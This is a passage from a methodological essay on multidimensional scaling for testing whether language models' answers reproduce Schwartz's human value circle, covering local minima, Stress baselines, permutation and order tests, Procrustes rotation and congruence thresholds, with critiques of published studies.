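The four-value example has local minima. If the program starts with openness next to conservation and self-enhancement next to self-transcendence, which is the wrong order, it arrives at a rectangle with sides of 1.449 and 1.146 and diagonals of 1.847. The rectangle's Stress-1 is about 0.23, four times that of the correct square. To reach the square, the points would have to move past one another, which would temporarily worsen the fit, so the program stops and reports the rectangle.

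The usual remedy is to start from many random configurations as well as the classical solution, and keep the map with the lowest Stress. Using students' judgments of how similar 12 countries are, Mair and colleagues got a Stress of 0.2185 from the classical start and 0.2178 from the best of 100 random starts. The gain was tiny, but the comparison takes only seconds.

Low Stress doesn't guarantee the right map, however. Borg and Mair placed nine points in a three-by-three grid, took the square roots of the distances between them as dissimilarities, and ran ordinal MDS from 100 random starts. The solutions fell into four main types. One was the original grid, with a Stress of 0.002. Another had the same Stress but squeezed the nine points into the three corners of a triangle. In a third, the points nearly collapsed onto a line, with a Stress of 0.008. Only the fourth fitted badly, with a Stress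 of 0.236.

The triangle is a degenerate solution, which satisfies the rank order by discarding almost all other information. Its distances come in only two sizes, large and almost zero. A Shepard diagram, which plots the distances on the map against the dissimilarities, shows this clearly because the points form a staircase with one or two big steps.

Borg and Mair recommend comparing the maps from many starts and choosing one that fits acceptably and makes sense. This is useful for exploring data, but risky when the question is whether a language model has the human value circle. A researcher who picks the most circular of several maps has partly assumed the answer. Starting from the theoretical circle carries a similar risk. If maps with similar Stress differ, it would be better to show every type of map found among them.

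### Good fits that mean little

In the example, the order of the dissimilarities requires only that opposites are further apart than neighbours. Every square meets this condition, so ordinal Stress is 0. The diamond after round 1 of the table also meets it, although one of its diagonals is 41% longer than the other. The result would also be the same if opposites correlated at −.01 instead of −.6, although they would then hardly conflict.

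Which maps fit perfectly depends on how the program treats ties, which are pairs with equal dissimilarities. The usual rule lets tied pairs have different distances on the map. If tied pairs must instead have equal distances, the four sides must be equal, as must the two diagonals, and only the square fits perfectly. But correlations from real data are seldom exactly equal, so the stricter rule rarely helps.

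Ordinal MDS can fit any four values perfectly on a flat map, whatever the data. In the example, an exact map of the four values needs three dimensions, and the third has an eigenvalue of 0.4. Subtracting 0.8 from every squared dissimilarity keeps them in the same order and lowers each of the three eigenvalues by 0.4. This removes the third dimension and leaves squared dissimilarities of 1.2 and 2.4, which are the squared side and diagonal of a square. For any other table of four values, adding or subtracting a suitable amount flattens the map in the same way.

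An ordinal map of the four broad groups therefore can't fail to fit, and its zero Stress is no evidence that a model resembles people. (Interval MDS also reaches zero in the example, but only because there are just two different dissimilarities, and a straight line can pass through any two points.)

A good fit is harder to achieve with more values. A flat map of V values has 2V coordinates, but four of its degrees of freedom only shift, turn or resize the map.

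| Values | Pairs to fit | Free quantities in a flat map |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 16 |
| 19 | 171 | 34 |

Another empty result looks even more like a value circle. If all pairs are equally dissimilar, the data have no structure, but Groenen and Borg report a proof that two-dimensional MDS still places the points in concentric circles. For four points, *Pictures of Stress* (de Leeuw, 2016) shows that the best map is a square. Its Stress-1 is about 0.17, and any order of the values around it fits equally well.

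This could easily happen with a language model. If the model answers at random, the centred scores of the 19 values will all correlate at roughly −.06, so the dissimilarities will be nearly constant. MDS could then produce a rounded map from noise. Groenen and Borg advise checking that the dissimilarities vary enough before interpreting any map. Because a round shape is weak evidence for the value circle, the important check is whether the values appear in the right order around it.

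### Dimensions and orientation

The researcher chooses the number of dimensions before running the program. Adding dimensions never worsens the best possible fit. In the example, Stress-1 falls from about 0.4 on a line to 0.056 on a flat map and zero in three dimensions, where two opposite corners of the square rise slightly and the other two sink. Local minima also tend to cause fewer problems with more dimensions, and Groenen and Borg describe the one-dimensional case as especially hard.

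Value researchers normally use two dimensions because the theory predicts that values form a circle. A third dimension may still be worth checking. If it lowers Stress a lot, the values differ in a way the two-dimensional map leaves out, and two values that look close together on that map may be far apart in the third dimension.

The axes of a map have no meaning in themselves, because shifting, turning or reflecting the map leaves every distance unchanged. The square in the example has a stress of 0.056 whether its corners are at the top, bottom, left and right or it sits flat on one side. With the corners at the top, bottom, left and right, openness and conservation are at the two ends of one axis. When the square sits flat, every value has equally large coordinates on both axes.

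Programs usually rotate the map so that the points spread out most along the horizontal axis. This is only a convention, and it doesn't determine the orientation of the square, which spreads equally in both directions. Two published maps may therefore look quite different even though their distances are identical. A Procrustes rotation can line them up for comparison.

The size of a map is also a convention. The R package smacof resizes the disparities so that their squares add up to the number of pairs. It would therefore draw the example in the same shape, but with sides of about 0.865 instead of 1.340.

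### How value research came to use MDS

Warren Torgerson published the first fully workable version of multidimensional scaling, classical scaling, in 1952. It required dissimilarities that could be treated as distances, but psychologists often trust only the order of their data. Roger Shepard, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote a program that needed only the order. Meulman's *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* dates the program's first stable map to 17 March 1961. His colleague Kruskal then turned the idea into a clear statistical problem by defining Stress and adding monotone regression.

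One of their early test cases was a set of judgments about how similar different colours look. The map was an almost perfect colour circle, although neither of them had built that shape into the method.

Louis Guttman developed his own version, smallest space analysis, in the same decade. Kruskal averages distances that are in the wrong order, whereas Guttman rearranges the distances into the right order and uses those as the targets. In the diamond above, one of the neighbouring pairs would get the short diagonal's 1.000 as its target, and the diagonal would get 1.118.

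More importantly, Kruskal and Guttman read the maps differently. Kruskal, like most users at the time, asked what the dimensions meant. Guttman started from a theory about the items and checked whether related items occupied the same region, whatever the direction of the axes. Groenen and Borg place Schwartz in Guttman's tradition. Schwartz divided the map into wedges around a centre, one for each type of value.

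Factor analysis, the standard tool in personality research, suits this theory less well. It describes each item by its loadings, or correlations with a few underlying factors, and researchers usually hope that each item will load strongly on only one. Two factors can describe values that are evenly spaced around a circle, but however the researcher rotates the factors, many values will lie between them and load on both. The factor solution can therefore look messy even when the values form an orderly circle.

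Generous raters also cause a problem for factor analysis, which tends to find a general factor in their raw ratings on which every value loads. Adding the same amount to every correlation doesn't change an ordinal map, because the pairs stay in the same order.

Classical scaling is closely related to principal component analysis, and both can recover the same two dimensions from the same data, so the contrast between the two methods shouldn't be exaggerated. The advantage of MDS for value research is mostly that it draws attention to which values are next to each other, which is what the theory predicts.

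### Software and settings

Most current work uses smacof, which de Leeuw and Mair introduced in *Multidimensional Scaling Using Majorization* (2009). A single command can produce a map, but it applies several default settings without notifying the researcher. The table lists the settings that a published study should report.

| Setting | What smacof does unless told otherwise | What to report |
|---|---|---|
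| Conversion of correlations | Uses √(1 − r), which gives the same map as √(2(1 − r)) | The formula |
| Type of scaling | Ratio MDS | Ratio, interval or ordinal |
| Ties | Lets tied pairs have different distances | The rule, if the scaling is ordinal |
| Dimensions | Two | The number, and Stress for one more |
| Starting map | Classical scaling | The number of random starts and the random seed |
| Measure of misfit | Stress-1 | The formula and the value |

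The command runs ratio MDS unless the user changes the type. Most value researchers have used a different type, and the Stress values of the two aren't comparable.

If the correlation between two values is missing, the program gives that pair a weight of zero, so it has no influence on the map. This works well if only a few pairs are missing. But a value whose score never varies has no correlations, so nothing determines where its point should go. The researcher has to leave that value out and report the omission.

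For 19 values, the table of dissimilarities has 171 numbers and the final coordinates are 38 more, so publishing both takes very little space. Other people can then use them to try a different type of scaling or look for a better minimum without querying the model again.

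## Testing whether the map is a circle

A map of ten values can look circular for reasons unrelated to values. Random answers, for example, can produce a rounded map. Drawing a line through the points in Schwartz's order also makes it easy to overlook how far some of them are from a circle.

Repetitive answers are worse, because they can produce a perfect circle. Suppose a model fills in the questionnaire 300 times but gives only three different sets of answers. Each value has only three different scores. Correlations don't depend on the mean or spread of the scores, and once those are fixed, three scores can vary in only one way, which can be expressed as an angle. Every value therefore lands on the same circle, and ratio MDS with d = √(2(1 − r)) has a Stress of 0. This happens with any three sets of answers, even random ones, as long as every value's scores vary.

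Several tests can catch such cases. They appear here roughly in order of strictness, starting with the easiest to pass.

### Stress against random data

In 1964, Kruskal labeled a Stress-1 of 0.20 poor, 0.10 fair, 0.05 good and 0.025 excellent. Mair and colleagues criticize later researchers for applying these labels mechanically, because Stress depends on the number of points. A two-dimensional map of ten values has 45 dissimilarities and 16 free parameters, or about 2.8 dissimilarities per parameter. A map of 19 values has 171 and 34, or about 5.0 per parameter, so noise in the larger data set is harder to fit and produces more Stress.

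The simulations in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling* show how large this effect is. They include flat maps of purely random dissimilarities, with these Stress-1 values:

| Points | Pairs | Ordinal: average | Ordinal: lowest 5% are below | Interval: average | Interval: lowest 5% are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | .060 | .003 | .138 | .075 |
| 10 | 45 | .190 | .153 | .236 | .204 |
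| 20 | 190 | .298 | .283 | .318 | .304 |
| 50 | 1,225 | .370 | .367 | .376 | .372 |

An ordinal map of ten values with a Stress of 0.15 is halfway between "fair" and "poor" on Kruskal's scale, but almost one in twenty random data sets produces a Stress at least that low. With only six points, the average Stress for random data is close to "good".

The labels are too harsh for larger maps. Another simulation started from known configurations of 20 points and added errors about as large as the variation in the true distances. The interval maps had an average Stress of 0.18, which is close to "poor", yet their coordinates correlated at .92 with the true ones after a Procrustes rotation.

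Fitting better than random data is still a weak test, because real data almost always pass it, as Borg, Groenen and Mair (2018) note in *Applied Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding*. Their map of the 40 PVQ40 items had a Stress of 0.179, while the lowest value from their simulated random data was 0.347.

A permutation test is sharper because it uses the study's own data. Mair, Borg and Rusch (2016), in *Goodness-of-Fit Assessment in Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding*, recommend a set of such checks over rules of thumb. When people have judged the dissimilarities directly, the program shuffles them among the pairs, makes a new map, and repeats this a few hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled maps whose Stress is as low as the real map's. Maps of values start from correlations, so the program instead shuffles each value's ratings separately among the respondents and recalculates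 the correlations.

Mair and colleagues give one example that fails the test and one that passes. Nine measures of managers' performance had a Stress of 0.241, and 29% of the shuffled maps did at least as well, so the test found no convincing structure. Seventeen symptoms of post-traumatic stress had a Stress of 0.184 and passed easily (p < .001), although no theory says that those symptoms form a circle. Passing means only that the data fit a flat map better than shuffled data do.

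With language models, identical sets of answers should count as one row before the shuffling starts. In the example with three sets of answers, shuffling all 300 rows would destroy the perfect fit, and the structure would appear highly significant. Shuffling only the three distinct rows leaves Stress at 0 every time, so the p-value is 1. If the map uses centred ratings, it also makes sense to shuffle the raw ratings before centring them, so that the real and shuffled data go through the same steps.

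### Forcing the values onto a circle

Circular MDS minimizes Stress while keeping every point on one circle. Each value's position is then just an angle, so the number of free quantities drops from 16 to 9 for ten values and from 34 to 18 for 19 values. This restriction can't lower the best possible Stress, and a small rise means that the unrestricted map was already nearly circular.

The smacof package offers two methods for fitting points to a circle. One keeps the points exactly on the circle from the start. The other adds a penalty for points that are off the circle, and a researcher can weaken the penalty to allow an approximate circle.

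Borg and Bardi made ordinal maps of the ten values in six samples, with and without constraining the values to a circle, using both raw and centred ratings. The table gives Stress-1.

| Sample | Questionnaire | Free map, raw | Free map, centred | Circle, raw | Circle, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327 British psychology students | SVS | .078 | .128 | .195 | .155 |
| 69 British students | PVQ40 | .074 | .086 | .165 | .106 |
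| 2,261 British residents | PVQ21 | .053 | .059 | .082 | .070 |
| 151 American adults | PVQ40 | .039 | .046 | .076 | .059 |
| 75 Iranian students | PVQ40 | .096 | .139 | .229 | .153 |
| 54,673 people in 29 European countries | PVQ21 | .038 | .039 | .101 | .045 |

All the maps passed permutation tests. In the European sample, constraining the points to a circle raised Stress from 0.038 to 0.101 with raw ratings, but only from 0.039 to 0.045 with centred ratings. Across the six samples, the rise ranged from 0.029 to 0.133 with raw ratings and from 0.006 to 0.027 with centred ratings.

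The difference probably comes from generous raters, who give most values high ratings. Their generosity affects some values more than others, and a value it hardly affects will correlate weakly with all the rest. MDS then has to place it far from them, outside the ring. Centring removes most of this effect.

Centring lowered Stress only for the circular maps, although Borg and Bardi's abstract reports lower Stress without that qualification. For the free maps, centring raised Stress in all six samples. Centring makes the map rounder but does not necessarily improve its fit.

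These figures provide a rough human baseline. If forcing a model's ten centred values onto a circle raised ordinal Stress by more than about 0.03, the increase would be larger than in any of these samples.

For comparison, Borg and colleagues also fitted a circular map to data that shouldn't form a circle, judgments of similarity among 12 countries. They report a rise in Stress from 0.225 for the free map to 0.271 for the circular one, which is not much larger than the rise from 0.051 to 0.085 in their example with values. However, their code uses ratio MDS for the free map of the countries and ordinal MDS for the circular one. Their best ordinal free map of the same data has a Stress of 0.185, so the circle actually raises Stress by 0.086. This distinguishes the country data from the values data much more clearly than the rise they report.

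A small rise in misfit when the points are forced onto a circle doesn't show which values are neighbours. With only three distinct sets of answers, the constraint doesn't increase the misfit. Borg and colleagues argue more generally that predicting a perfect circle is rarely interesting as a theory unless one also predicts the order of the points.

### Regions for items, points for scores

Circular MDS suits maps that show each value as one point, using the average of its items. Other maps show every item separately. On these maps, the items for one value should fill a wedge that widens outwards from the centre, and a researcher checks whether boundaries can separate the wedges. The earlier figures for samples that separate all ten values come from these item maps.

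Drawing the boundaries by hand gives the researcher a lot of freedom. Borg and colleagues show a map of 36 Morse code signals on which some boundaries are so twisted that they doubt new data would reproduce them. Forcing the boundaries to be straight raised Stress only from 0.18 to 0.21, and they prefer the resulting map.

They also describe a stricter test, from a study of 54 aspects of workplace culture. The researchers used Schwartz's theory to assign each aspect to a quadrant of the map, then forced the scaling to place it there. They repeated the scaling with 1,000 random classifications, and none fitted as well as the theoretical one. The same procedure would work for a model's answers to the 57 items of the PVQ-RR.

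Both kinds of map are worth making, because a value's average can fit the circle even if its three items correlate only weakly with one another. Rozen and colleagues found such inconsistency in models without personas.

### The order of the values

Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 distinct orders. With one value fixed at the top, the other nine can follow it in 9! = 362,880 ways, but half of these are mirror images of the other half and count as the same order, because a map can be reflected freely. Nineteen values have about 3.2 quadrillion distinct orders. The four broad groups have only three, so a random arrangement of them is right a third of the time.

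The order of the values on a map comes from each point's angle around the centre. An exact match with the theory would be very strong evidence against a random order, but a reasonable test doesn't require one. Only 66 of the 181,440 possible orders, or about 1 in 2,700, are at most two swaps of neighbouring values away from the predicted order, including the predicted order itself.

The researcher should choose the predicted order before looking at the map, including which of the two published orders to use for universalism and benevolence. Borg and Bardi use the original order, and the refined theory swaps these two values.

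In human samples, most deviations from the predicted order are swaps between neighbouring values. When Borg and Bardi mapped respondents and values together, the ten values were only "largely ordered as predicted", but the oppositions between the broad groups appeared in every sample. A model that swaps achievement and power is therefore behaving much like a human sample, but one that puts power next to benevolence, which belongs to the opposing group, is not.

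Tradition is especially hard to place. In the original theory, it lies in the same direction as conformity but further from the centre, so their order around the ring means little. Its content is also mixed, since one of its two PVQ21 items is about being satisfied with what one has and the other is about religion. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's value circle...*, analysed a survey of 3,272 residents of Mannheim, Germany, and found that religion fits into the circle but also has a component of its own.

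A single map doesn't show how certain the order is. Bootstrapping can help by repeatedly sampling the original respondents with replacement and making a new map from each sample. Mair and colleagues did this 500 times for 16 symptoms of depression and found that trouble falling asleep moved a good deal between maps. With a language model, the program should sample whole personas, including all their repeated runs. The share of maps in which two neighbours swap places would then show whether their order is stable enough to interpret.

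### Starting from the theoretical circle

Some value researchers have taken the starting map from the theory, as Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz did in 2011 with data from the European Social Survey.

Starting from the theoretical positions makes a poor local minimum less likely if the theory is roughly right. Maps from different samples also tend to have the same orientation, which makes them easier to compare. If a value ends up far from its theoretical position, the data must have moved it there.

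But a value may also stay in its theoretical position without much support from the data. In the earlier example with four values, the program kept the wrong order it started from, although another order fitted much better. A theoretical start can preserve the theoretical order in the same way. If all the dissimilarities are equal, nothing in the data favours changing the order the program was given.

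Borg and colleagues call this a weak form of confirmation, which seems right. The theoretical start is harmless if many random starts lead to the same order and don't reach a lower Stress. Another useful check is to start from the same circle with the value names shuffled. If those maps keep their shuffled orders and fit about as well, the data don't determine the order. This check matters more for language models than for people, because a model's answers may contain very little structure and we are testing whether they form the human circle.

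### Correlations and distance round the circle

The strictest test uses the correlations directly, without a map. On a circle, the correlation between two values should fall as the number of steps between them increases. Ten values form ten pairs at each distance from one to four steps, and five pairs at five steps. Each pair should correlate more highly than every pair that is further apart, which gives 800 predictions.

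The randomisation test of hypothesised order relations counts how many of the predicted relations are correct. Its index is the number of correct predictions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of predictions. If 680 are correct and 120 are wrong, the index is 0.70. A perfect circle scores 1, and random orders average about 0.

To find the p-value, the program shuffles the names of the values many times and counts how often the index is at least as high as it was with the original names. Shuffling leaves the 45 correlations unchanged, so the test doesn't require them to be independent, which they aren't, since each value appears in nine of them.

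The 800 predictions go beyond the theory, which fixes the order of the values but not their spacing. If tradition and conformity are very close together and power and security are far apart, some neighbours will correlate less than values two steps apart elsewhere on the circle. In 200 of the predictions, the two correlations share a starting value and run in the same direction around the circle, such as stimulation with hedonism and stimulation with achievement. These depend much less on the spacing, so a study could usefully report them separately.

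Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a simpler version of this test in *Value Faces*. They built a tool that shows people which values they express in different relationships. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat logs, which the software divided into 5,869 conversations. The language model Gemma 3 27B then rated how strongly the participant expressed each of the ten values in each conversation, from 1 to 5, or recorded that there was no evidence.

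The correlations were across conversations, after an adjustment for differences between participants:

| Steps round the circle | Pairs of values | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 10 | .26 |
| 2 | 10 | .09 |
| 3 | 10 | .03 |
| 4 | 10 | −.10 |
| 5 (opposites) | 5 | −.17 |

The averages fall at every step, as the theory predicts. Individual pairs vary much more, and the rank correlation between distance and correlation is only about −.55. Some pairs also have much less data than others, because Gemma found evidence about tradition in only 18% of the conversations and about universalism in 21%. Koo and colleagues report p < .001 for the overall trend. A test that shuffled the value names would be safer, though a trend this regular would probably still be significant.

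The harder problem is that Gemma produced the ratings. The prompt described it as a psychology assistant specializing in Schwartz's theory, included the definitions of all ten values, and requested all ten ratings together. The ratings could therefore fit the theory, or reflect similarities between the definitions, regardless of what the participants expressed.

Koo and colleagues did not have human annotators check the ratings, because the chats were private. Instead, before showing participants any results, they asked them whether they expressed a given value more in one relationship than in another. Of the answers that weren't neutral, 71% agreed with the direction Gemma's ratings implied. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect real differences, although the questions covered only the largest differences the system had found. The questions don't test whether the map is a circle,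 because each one compared the same value in two relationships rather than two different values.

The falling correlations are a reasonable check for large errors, since a model that confused power with benevolence would probably fail it. They are weaker evidence that the participants' own values form a circle. Rating each value in a separate conversation, with a plain definition and no mention of Schwartz, would show how much of the pattern depends on the prompt.

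## Comparing a model's map with the human map

A language model's map can arrange values in a circle in the right order and still differ from the human map, for instance by placing values close together that are farther apart on the human map. To measure such differences, a researcher has to align the two maps, because maps from MDS rarely line up at first.

Borg and Mair (2022), in *A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations*, compare maps of East and West Germans' work values, using a survey from soon after reunification that asked how important 13 aspects of work were to them. The two maps were hard to compare by eye, but rotating and resizing one showed that they were quite similar.

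A map's position, size and orientation are arbitrary, and so is whether it is mirrored, but a direct comparison of coordinates would count differences in these as disagreement.

### Procrustes rotation

Procrustes rotation removes these four differences. For a flat map it has five steps:

1. Shift both maps so that the coordinates on each axis average zero. Call the table of human coordinates H and the model's M, with one row per value.
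2. Calculate C = HᵀM. This is a table of two rows and two columns. Each entry multiplies one human axis by one model axis, value by value, and adds up the products.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, C = PΣQᵀ. P and Q are rotations, possibly with a reflection. Σ contains two singular values, σ₁ and σ₂, which are never negative and measure how strongly the maps agree along two perpendicular directions.
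4. Turn the model's map by multiplying its coordinates by T = QPᵀ, which may also reflect it.
5. Multiply the result by s = (σ₁ + σ₂)/Σm², where Σm² is the sum of the model's squared coordinates.

Procrustes analysis shifts, turns, reflects and resizes one map to minimize the sum of squared distances between its points and the matching points on the other. If one map has 19 values and the other has ten, the average position of the narrower values that make up a broader one (the three kinds of universalism, for example) can stand in for it.

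Suppose the human map has the four broad groups of values at the corners of a square, and the model's map has openness and self-enhancement the wrong way round:

| Value | Human map | Model's map |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Self-enhancement | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Conservation | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Self-transcendence | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both maps are already centred, and all four entries of C equal 1. The singular values are 2 and 0. The squared coordinates add up to 4 in each map, so the Procrustes correlation is:

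r = (σ₁ + σ₂)/√(Σh² Σm²) = (2 + 0)/√(4 × 4) = .50

This is the ordinary correlation between the coordinates of the human map and those of the fitted map.

The resizing factor is also .50, so the fitted map is half the size of the human one. Conservation and self-transcendence lie in the right direction but 0.5 too close to the centre, and the other two values are each 1.12 from their correct positions. The squared distances add up to 3. Dividing this by 4, the human map's sum of squared distances from the centre, gives a standardized squared difference of .75, which always equals 1 − r². Three quarters of the variation in the human map is therefore unexplained.

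The shrinking is a normal result of the fitting. Borg and Mair prove that the ratio of the fitted map's size to the human map's size always equals r. When the errors point in different directions, no rotation can remove them all, and pulling the points towards the centre reduces the error that remains.

Because one singular value is 0, two solutions are equally good, so the data don't determine which pair of values is misplaced. The program can leave the model's map as it is, or reflect it across a diagonal, which corrects openness and self-enhancement but misplaces the other two values.

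### Other measures of agreement

The congruence coefficient compares one axis at a time. It multiplies each value's coordinate on the human axis by its coordinate on the fitted axis, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the two sums of squares:

φ = Σhm/√(Σh² Σm²)

Both coefficients are .50 on the axes above, but they become 1 and 0 if the researcher first rotates the human map by 45 degrees. The model perfectly reproduces the diagonal that separates personal focus (openness and self-enhancement) from social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). The two maps are unrelated on the other diagonal, which separates growth from self-protection. Coefficients for separate axes therefore mean little unless the researcher fixes the direction of the human axes in advance and says what they represent.

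A second congruence coefficient, usually written c, applies the same formula to the distances between points, so it needs no rotation. Some studies also report alienation, which is √(1 − c²).

Representational similarity analysis can compare people and a model without a map. It takes the dissimilarities between all pairs of values (171 pairs for 19 values) and calculates the rank correlation between the list for people and the list for the model. This avoids local minima, degenerate solutions and the distortion from reducing the data to a few dimensions. It loses that advantage if the distances come from a map, as in Zheng and colleagues' study, which measured them in the same three-dimensional space it used for the Procrustes correlation.

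The measures give very different impressions of the swapped square. The last column averages each measure over every possible order of the four values.

| Measure | Correct order | Openness and self-enhancement swapped | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes correlation, r | 1 | .50 | .67 |
| Standardized squared difference, 1 − r² | 0 | .75 | .50 |
| Congruence, personal–social axis | 1 | 1 | .67 |
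| Congruence, growth–protection axis | 1 | 0 | .67 |
| Congruence of distances, c | 1 | .96 | .97 |
| Rank correlation of dissimilarities | 1 | −.50 | 0 |

The rank correlation is negative because both pairs that are furthest apart for people are neighbours in the model's map. The value of c is still close to 1 because it is calculated from distances, which are all positive, and the squares have the same mixture of short and long distances.

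Only r and 1 − r² convert exactly into each other. SciPy, a common Python library, reports 1 − r² as "disparity", so a disparity of .36 corresponds to an r of √(1 − .36), or .80. If both maps spread equally along both axes, r is also the average of the two axis coefficients. No general formula converts r into c or into the rank correlation, so a study should report the measure it used for both people and models.

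### Agreement by chance

When four values sit at the corners of a square, the lowest possible r after rotation is .50, so that score is not evidence of moderate agreement. The values have only three distinct orders, and both wrong ones give .50. Rotation always produces some agreement because the orientation is chosen to maximise it.

The problem shrinks as the number of points grows but doesn't disappear. In Borg and Mair's simulations, two random maps of 13 points had an average r of .37, and two random maps of 50 points still had .19. For c the picture is much worse. They started with 100 points and mixed in more and more noise:

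| Share of noise in the second map | r | c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .99 | 1.00 |
| 50% | .71 | .89 |
| 100% | .08 | .81 |

Even pure noise gives a c of .81, so Borg and Mair recommend comparing any such coefficient with the results for random configurations.

Langeheine (1982), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measures of Fit*, had already simulated chance agreement between maps of 5 to 30 points. It fell with more points and rose with more dimensions. He then re-examined a study that had fitted six people's three-dimensional maps of 15 objects to a common target and judged the fit by rules of thumb. The six correlations ran from .41 to .71. Since 5% of random maps scored above .49, only three of the six maps agreed with the target more than chance would explain.

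For value maps, shuffling the value names on the model's map gives a better baseline than generating random points. The program rotates the map again after each shuffle, so rotation raises the shuffled scores just as it raised the real one. Shuffling also keeps the shape of both maps, so the baseline already includes any similarity that comes only from their being round. For two circles of ten evenly spaced values, c averages .89 when the order is random, compared with .81 for points scattered over a disc.

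The baseline for chance agreement needs the same number of points and dimensions as the real comparison. With 140 statements in three dimensions, as in Zheng and colleagues' study, chance agreement should be roughly .1. Several of the study's Procrustes scores are no higher than that, so they are better read as showing no detectable resemblance than as showing slight resemblance.

### How closely people agree with one another

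A model's score should also be compared with how closely human samples agree with each other. Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural Equivalence of the Values Domain Across Cultures*, compared a student sample and a teacher sample from each of 38 countries. They found that Schwartz's theory represented the average structure very well. But student samples matched that average better than teacher samples did, and Western countries matched it better than other countries did.

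Some of these differences are sampling noise. *Are individual level and country level value structures different* (2010) used Procrustes analysis to compare the map of values across individuals with the map across countries. The two structures were substantially similar, and the small number of countries accounted for part of the difference between them. A map based on few rows is noisier, so it will match any reference less closely even if the underlying structure is the same.

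The human comparison should therefore use samples about as large as the model's set of independent respondents. If a researcher has answers from 300 distinct personas, the fair question is how well 300 people would match the pooled human map. Their agreement is the ceiling for the model's score, at least approximately. (A model can exceed it, since personas may be less noisy than people, but a higher score wouldn't make the model more human than humans.)

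Because the coordinates of the 49 group maps are public, a researcher can easily make a simple comparison by fitting each group's map to the pooled map, calculating r, and seeing where the model's r falls among the 49 results.

In an invented example, a model has an r of .80, shuffled maps average .35, and most human groups score between .90 and .97. The model has learned much of the human structure, but it resembles the pooled map less than most human groups do. Without the shuffled and human scores, a reader could take .80 as either a success or a failure.

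Zheng and colleagues left out each of their 35 participants in turn and found that the three human factors hardly changed, with average correlations of .95 to .997. This shows that no single person determined the result, but it doesn't provide a ceiling for a model's agreement with humans, because it doesn't measure how well a second group of 35 people would agree with the first. Splitting the participants into random halves would at least have estimated that.

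### Uncertainty

Bootstrapping whole personas, as in the test of the order of the values, also shows how much a score might change with different personas. Each resample requires repeating every step from the correlations to the rotation, and the spread of the resulting scores gives a margin of error. The spread is more useful than the average, which tends to be lower than the original score because resampling adds noise to a map that already contains some.

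The pooled human correlations come from more than 53,000 people, so ordinary sampling error is small. The results depend more on which groups took part, and resampling the 49 groups would capture that uncertainty.

Zheng and colleagues resampled the statements instead of the respondents. This tests whether a different selection of moral statements would have changed the score, but not whether different participants or another ten runs would have.

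A more common mistake is to treat pairs of values as if they were independent respondents. Pellert and colleagues correlated the human and embedding-based similarities of all 171 pairs and found .74, with an interval from .66 to .80. This matches the 95% interval that the standard formula gives for 171 independent observations. But each value appears in 18 pairs, so one unusual value can shift all 18 at once, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

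### Where the .85 threshold comes from

Researchers often say that a map replicates the human structure if its congruence coefficients exceed .85, a threshold borrowed from factor analysis. In *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020) trace it to a 1977 study by Haven and ten Berge, in which practitioners judged how similar pairs of factors were and tended to see a match once congruence reached .85. A later repeat of the study treated .85 to .94 as fair similarity and counted two factors as equal only at .95 or above. Other proposed thresholds range from .80 to .95.

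The .85 threshold is based on factor analysts' judgments of how similar two factors had to look. It doesn't come from a statistical test or depend on the number of points.

It also fits maps imperfectly. Factor loadings are often mostly positive, and numbers with the same sign look congruent whatever their pattern. Lovik and colleagues cite a list of positive numbers whose congruence with any reordering of itself is at least .67. A centred map doesn't have this problem, because its coordinates average zero on each axis, so the coefficient becomes an ordinary correlation. In that respect, .85 is stricter for maps than for factor loadings. But Procrustes rotation raises the coefficients, particularly when there are few points.

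Lovik and colleagues propose ignoring minus signs when adding up the products. This helps to match factors whose signs may be reversed by accident, but it would be a serious error here because values on opposite sides of a map have coordinates with opposite signs. The modified coefficient would treat a value on the wrong side as if it were on the correct side.

The threshold is still convenient for comparing a new result with earlier ones, provided it is applied to separate axes. It is useless for c, because the swapped square scores .96 and even shuffled circles usually pass.

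### Which human map to use

A researcher can compare the model's map with the theoretical circle, with pooled human data or with data from one country. The theoretical circle has no sampling error and is available for any number of values. But its even spacing is only a drawing convention, so a model that bunches values together exactly as people do would get a worse Procrustes score. The order and correlation tests are better for checking the theoretical order because they test it directly.

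Pooled data from the 49 groups are the best default because they include the real spacing between values and averaging removes the peculiarities of single samples. But averaging also hides important systematic differences between countries. Fontaine and colleagues found a sharper contrast between growth and protection values in more developed countries. *The structural organization of human values* (2011) replicated this with three rounds of the European Social Survey, and also found fewer deviations from the circle in these countries.

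A low score on the growth–protection axis may therefore mean that a model resembles people in some countries more than it resembles the pooled average. Fitting the model's map to each of the 49 group maps would show whether it does. A single country's map is also the right reference when the prompt assigns personas from that country, such as Ghana. However, one country's map is noisier than the pooled map, and choosing the best match out of 49 after seeing the results will make the agreement look better than it is.

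### A good score with a value in the wrong place

Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) provide a clear case of a problem that is not visible in an overall score. For *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to elaborate on the PVQ-RR items, definitions of the values, or the values' names. They then counted how often the replies used words from a dictionary of 1,068 terms linked to the ten values, mapped the correlations between the counts, and rotated each map towards the theoretical circle.

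The overall similarity was .92 to .93 for the three kinds of prompt, a level the paper describes as relatively acceptable. The coefficients were .83 to .92 for the first axis but only .41 to .53 for the second. Universalism was next to conformity and security instead of near benevolence, and self-direction and hedonism had swapped places with two of the three kinds of prompt.

The alienation figures reported alongside the overall similarity score equal √(1 − c²), where c is that score, so the score must be the congruence of distances. A score of .92 is not impressive, because the chance level is .81 to .89, depending on the shape of the map. The low similarity on the second axis is the better guide to how well these maps match.

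An invented example shows how little one misplaced value affects c. Take ten values evenly spaced around a circle and change the model's copy in one of two ways:

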